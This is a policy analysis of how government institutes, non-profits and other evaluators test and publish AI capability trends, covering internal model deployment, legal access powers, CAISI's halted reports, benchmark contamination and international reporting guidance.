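AISI could make this bias visible by switching to a dashed line from the date a developer announces a stronger model that AISI has not tested. It could also plot the developer's own score as a separate point, marked as unverified. That score would be less reliable than an independent test, but better than a flat line that readers could mistake for a finding.

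### Models that stay inside the company

Release dates cause a similar problem even when AISI has full access to every released model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would use the most advanced AI systems internally first. In November 2026 AISI's directors told the prime minister that this was increasingly happening. According to Inc. Russia, companies were using their strongest models in their own laboratories for months before release, and might never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers could therefore learn late what AI can do.

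OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, practical use by OpenAI's employees, and release to others. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. The delay may well make the public safer, but it also makes release dates a worse measure of progress. A chart arranged by release date would show a slower advance even if capabilities inside the company were growing as fast as before.

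A delay between internal use and release affects the measured doubling time in the same way as missing models. If the delay is always three months, the doubling time is unaffected. If it grows from two months to six over a year, a true doubling time of 4.7 months will look like 7.1. A model that is never released would not appear on the chart under the rule AISI used in December 2025, because it has no release date.

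The AI Security Institute's (AISI) primer of 30 November 2026 covers AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI. It sets out what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. According to the primer, AI agents already write code and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. This suggests that outsiders would need to know how much of the work AI does, which decisions people still make, and whether safety testing is keeping up.

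Companies have shared some figures on how they use AI in their own research. Inc. Russia reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding share awards. At Anthropic, AI plays a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of research work, but the company has recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

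These numbers show a large change in how the companies work. They are less informative about the pace of research, because six days of agent work may include many failed experiments, and customer prices are not OpenAI's own costs. The companies also produce the estimates themselves. Results from the same capability tests on each internal model, with the date employees began using it, would be more useful. AISI could then plot its trend line by date of first use instead of release date, and publish it later if the dates were commercially sensitive.

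AISI is already trying to influence what happens before release. In October it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). According to Inc. Russia, AISI also plans to publish draft industry standards on monitoring, risk management and the transparency of automated research. Developers will be free to ignore these standards. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to go further. It recommends that companies publish information about trends in automated AI research, and that Congress require transparency about how they manage the risks and report incidents.

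### Legal powers of access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, so it does not depend only on their goodwill for access. Articles 91 and 92 let it demand documents and, if these do not show whether a company is complying, test the model itself. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

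The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but does not require it to publish its test results. Under Article 78, officials must also protect trade secrets and sensitive security information.

The United States also shows that a government can have ample access to models while publishing little about them. The White House has enough influence over American developers to ask them to keep models from an ally. Yet *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that it decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). AISI has published named results for several models, even though it cannot compel developers to cooperate.

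A British law modelled on the EU's would help if a developer sold a model in the UK but refused to let AISI test it. It probably would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer in Britain. Making transparency a condition of operating in the country has the same limit. A company can avoid the condition by keeping its newest model in its home country, and its own government may be asking it to do so.

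Parliament could still help readers learn more about the models on sale in Britain by requiring AISI to publish safeguard results for named models after a fixed period for repairs, whether or not the developer agrees. AISI would then have less room to withhold this information in exchange for cooperation, and a company with weak safeguards would know its deadline for fixing them.

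## How other evaluators publish capability trends

AISI left the models' names out of its Trends Report and kept most of its tasks private. Other evaluators have chosen differently. The most important differences for a reader are who does the measuring, whether the evaluator names the models, whether the tasks are public, how often results come out, and who can stop publication.

### The American centre

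AISI's closest counterpart is an office in the US Department of Commerce that began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed twice. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the office would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an order President Trump signed in September, which told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

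The office published its main evaluations under the name CAISI, and they identify the models tested. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, the month the model came out, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The choice of Chinese models is political. According to NIST, Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of China's frontier models, and the office also serves as American industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI risks little by naming a Chinese model's weaknesses, because it does not need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model.

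### Eight months behind

CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its comparison over time uses 35 models and 16 benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

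p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

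In DeepSeek's own tests, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, which help explain the difference.

| Benchmark | Field | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | Yes | 74% | 79% |
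| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | From a public platform | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | No, but some outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek's model kept up on public science and maths questions but was 16 or 17 points behind on the two sets that are not public. Test contamination would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. For example, the model may be worse at unfamiliar problems and long tasks. It was also 14 points behind on cyber challenges from a public platform, and the maths scores are too close to 100 to separate good models. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad.

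The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. Each of the five fields counts equally, so mathematics, where the models nearly tie, matters as much as cyber security. CAISI gives error bars for the models' scores but no range for the eight-month figure, and it estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from only some of the tasks. The evaluation also doesn't cover chemical or biological misuse or the strength of safeguards, which are among the subjects where a government can add the most.

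### When a government stops publishing

The series stopped soon afterwards. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the news to another outlet's anonymous sources. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI still came out in July, but in November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

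The centre kept testing, according to Transformer's sources, so the American government still collects evidence that the public no longer sees. In August, members of Congress began asking why, AP reports. By then the centre had lost two directors since April, one within days of his appointment. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House.

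CAISI had the models and the results, but its own government kept the results from readers, which is a different threat to publication from a company refusing access. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. That would protect the reports only if the law required the centre to publish them. AISI is also part of a government department, so British ministers could probably stop its reports in the same way, though there is no sign that they have tried.

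### A review with updates

The International AI Safety Report depends less on any one government. Its writers review published research rather than test models themselves. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel to comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. AISI hosts the report's secretariat, so the writers are not entirely separate from it.

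The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field changes a lot in a year, two shorter "key updates" came out between them, one in October 2025 on capabilities and one in November on safeguards and risk management.

The second edition shows why even that may not be enough. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the month the edition came out, and METR later estimated the model's 80 per cent time horizon at just over an hour. The review's figure was accurate for the evidence available but was out of date almost immediately.

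A review makes up for this with breadth. It can compare AISI's results with those of companies and universities, and cover effects on jobs or privacy that AISI does not test. But it can use only what others publish, so if governments keep their results on biological weapons private, the review cannot cover them.

### METR and Epoch AI

METR and Epoch AI publish new results without waiting for an annual edition. METR adds named models to its public chart of time horizons, which lists Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the chart provides no evidence on laboratory work or safeguards.

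Some of METR's tasks are public, and Opus 4.6's time horizon was much longer when they were included than on the private tasks alone. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the private tasks may also be harder for AI models.

METR usually decides for itself what to publish, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its August 2025 report on GPT-5 because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. METR disclosed this in the report and said it was not true of its other reports. The approval does not show that OpenAI changed any finding, but it is an example of a non-profit accepting a company's veto in return for better access and telling readers about it.

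Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, using a method similar to CAISI's, and anyone can download the data. In January 2026 Epoch used the index to estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. CAISI's estimate is close, at eight months. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not independent because they share much of their method and some benchmarks, such as GPQA-Diamond.

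The index has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it combines, including contamination. It also provides little information about the most hazardous skills, because nobody should publish a benchmark that contains correct instructions for making a pathogen.

An evaluator's funding can be a problem even when its data are open. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult maths problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing this until December 2024. Readers who had seen OpenAI's models do well on the benchmark could reasonably have wanted to know sooner.

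### What the international network has agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK coordinates it in 2026.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that the members drew up after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. Several concern reporting. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe each evaluation separately, explain how they got the best performance from the model, and state how uncertain the results are. Reports should make the main findings clear to non-specialists and include enough detail about methods and choices for others to replicate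 the results.

The Trends Report does well on clarity but badly on replication. AISI could reply that the members asked for evaluations to be repeatable "in principle" and left open what information evaluators should share. The members also did not settle how flexible a report template should be, what evaluators with limited money should test first, whether every evaluation needs a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, or how to test a whole AI system and not just its model.

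In July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, but should withhold dangerous datasets, attack methods that could help criminals, and test questions that might leak into training data. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, an evaluator would explain how it made and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples. Trusted governments and developers could see more than the public.

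AISI's practice matches much of this, with the important exception of naming models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute says evaluators should at least disclose the model and its settings, and none of its three reasons for withholding information covers a model's name. It also says evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, which for AISI could include what it has agreed with companies in return for access.

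The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document in July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends, for instance, that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on one part of a test and report the score from another part, because otherwise they may tune the prompts to the questions that produce the reported score. It suggests keeping 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final score as a starting point.

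The rule makes the final score less precise. If AISI kept a quarter of its roughly 280 biology questions for the final score, it would report results on about 70, and the standard error would double. Under the guidance, evaluators with large question sets can use different proportions, since the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

It covers only automated tests of what models can do, mainly those that evaluators take from others. It leaves out tests of safeguards, trials of how much AI helps people, and how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. AISI's chemistry and biology questions come closest to what it covers, though AISI wrote those itself. Most of the findings that made news in December 2025 fall outside its scope.

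### Whether shared rules would make reports comparable

Shared reporting rules, such as a common template for listing the models, fields and dates, would help readers see why two reports seem to disagree. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models on cyber tasks, while CAISI estimated a gap of eight months between a Chinese model and American ones in five fields. These estimates could both be right because they come from different comparisons.

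Evaluators can follow the same reporting rules and still measure capabilities differently. CAISI allowed a million "weighted" tokens per attempt on its cyber benchmark, while AISI caps attempts at 2.5 million ordinary ones. Weighted tokens count some kinds of token more heavily than others, so readers cannot tell from these figures which limit is more generous. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should score answers the same way for every model but may vary prompts and settings to find a model's best performance. Two institutes could therefore both follow the guidance and get different scores for the same model.

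Readers could compare two national trends more directly if the institutes had tested some of the same models. In an invented example, one institute scores models A and B at 800 and 1,000, while another scores them at 50 and 70. Each point on the second scale then equals 10 on the first, so a new model that scores 85 on the second scale would correspond to 1,150 on the first. The conversion works only if both tests measure the same skill. Two shared models are too few to confirm that, but with ten or twenty the conversion could be quite reliable.

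To compare the two institutes' results, a reader has to know which models both tested. AISI leaves out the models' names, so outsiders cannot compare its trends with American ones, even if each report is excellent. The institutes could make the comparison privately and publish the result, or use a shared code for each model. Running a few of the same private tasks would work even better, although each institute would have to trust the other to keep the tasks out of training data.

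Reporting rules cannot help if a government publishes nothing. The United States belongs to the network, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the agreed practices to American readers, but the administration stopped CAISI's reports within months. The members have not committed to publishing on fixed dates, which would do more for comparability than a more detailed template.

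### The publishers compared

Private tests are much harder to contaminate than public benchmarks, and American officials evidently value this. In July 2026 NIST introduced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But readers have to trust whoever runs such tests, so it matters more who can block or change the results.

A reader who wants to know how fast AI is improving in general can start with Epoch AI or METR, whose figures are recent and fairly easy to check. Governments' private tests are often the only good source on dangerous biological capabilities or the strength of safeguards. The International AI Safety Report is more useful for checking whether other research supports a claim than for learning what the newest model can do.

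| Publisher | Who measures | Does it name models? | Are the tasks public? | How often it publishes | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A government institute | Not in the Trends Report, but in several posts since | Some, but not the hazardous ones | One Trends Report in December 2025; posts on single topics since | Probably ministers |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | A government office | Yes | Some | Irregularly, until the halt in June 2026 | The administration, which has done so |
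| International AI Safety Report | Other researchers, whose work the writers review | Yes, where its sources do | Depends on the source | About once a year, with two updates in 2025 | The writers decide |
| METR | A non-profit | Yes | Some | When it has tested a new model | Usually only METR; OpenAI had to approve one report |
| Epoch AI | Epoch and other evaluators, whose scores it combines | Yes | Mostly | Continuously | Epoch, though a contract once delayed a disclosure |
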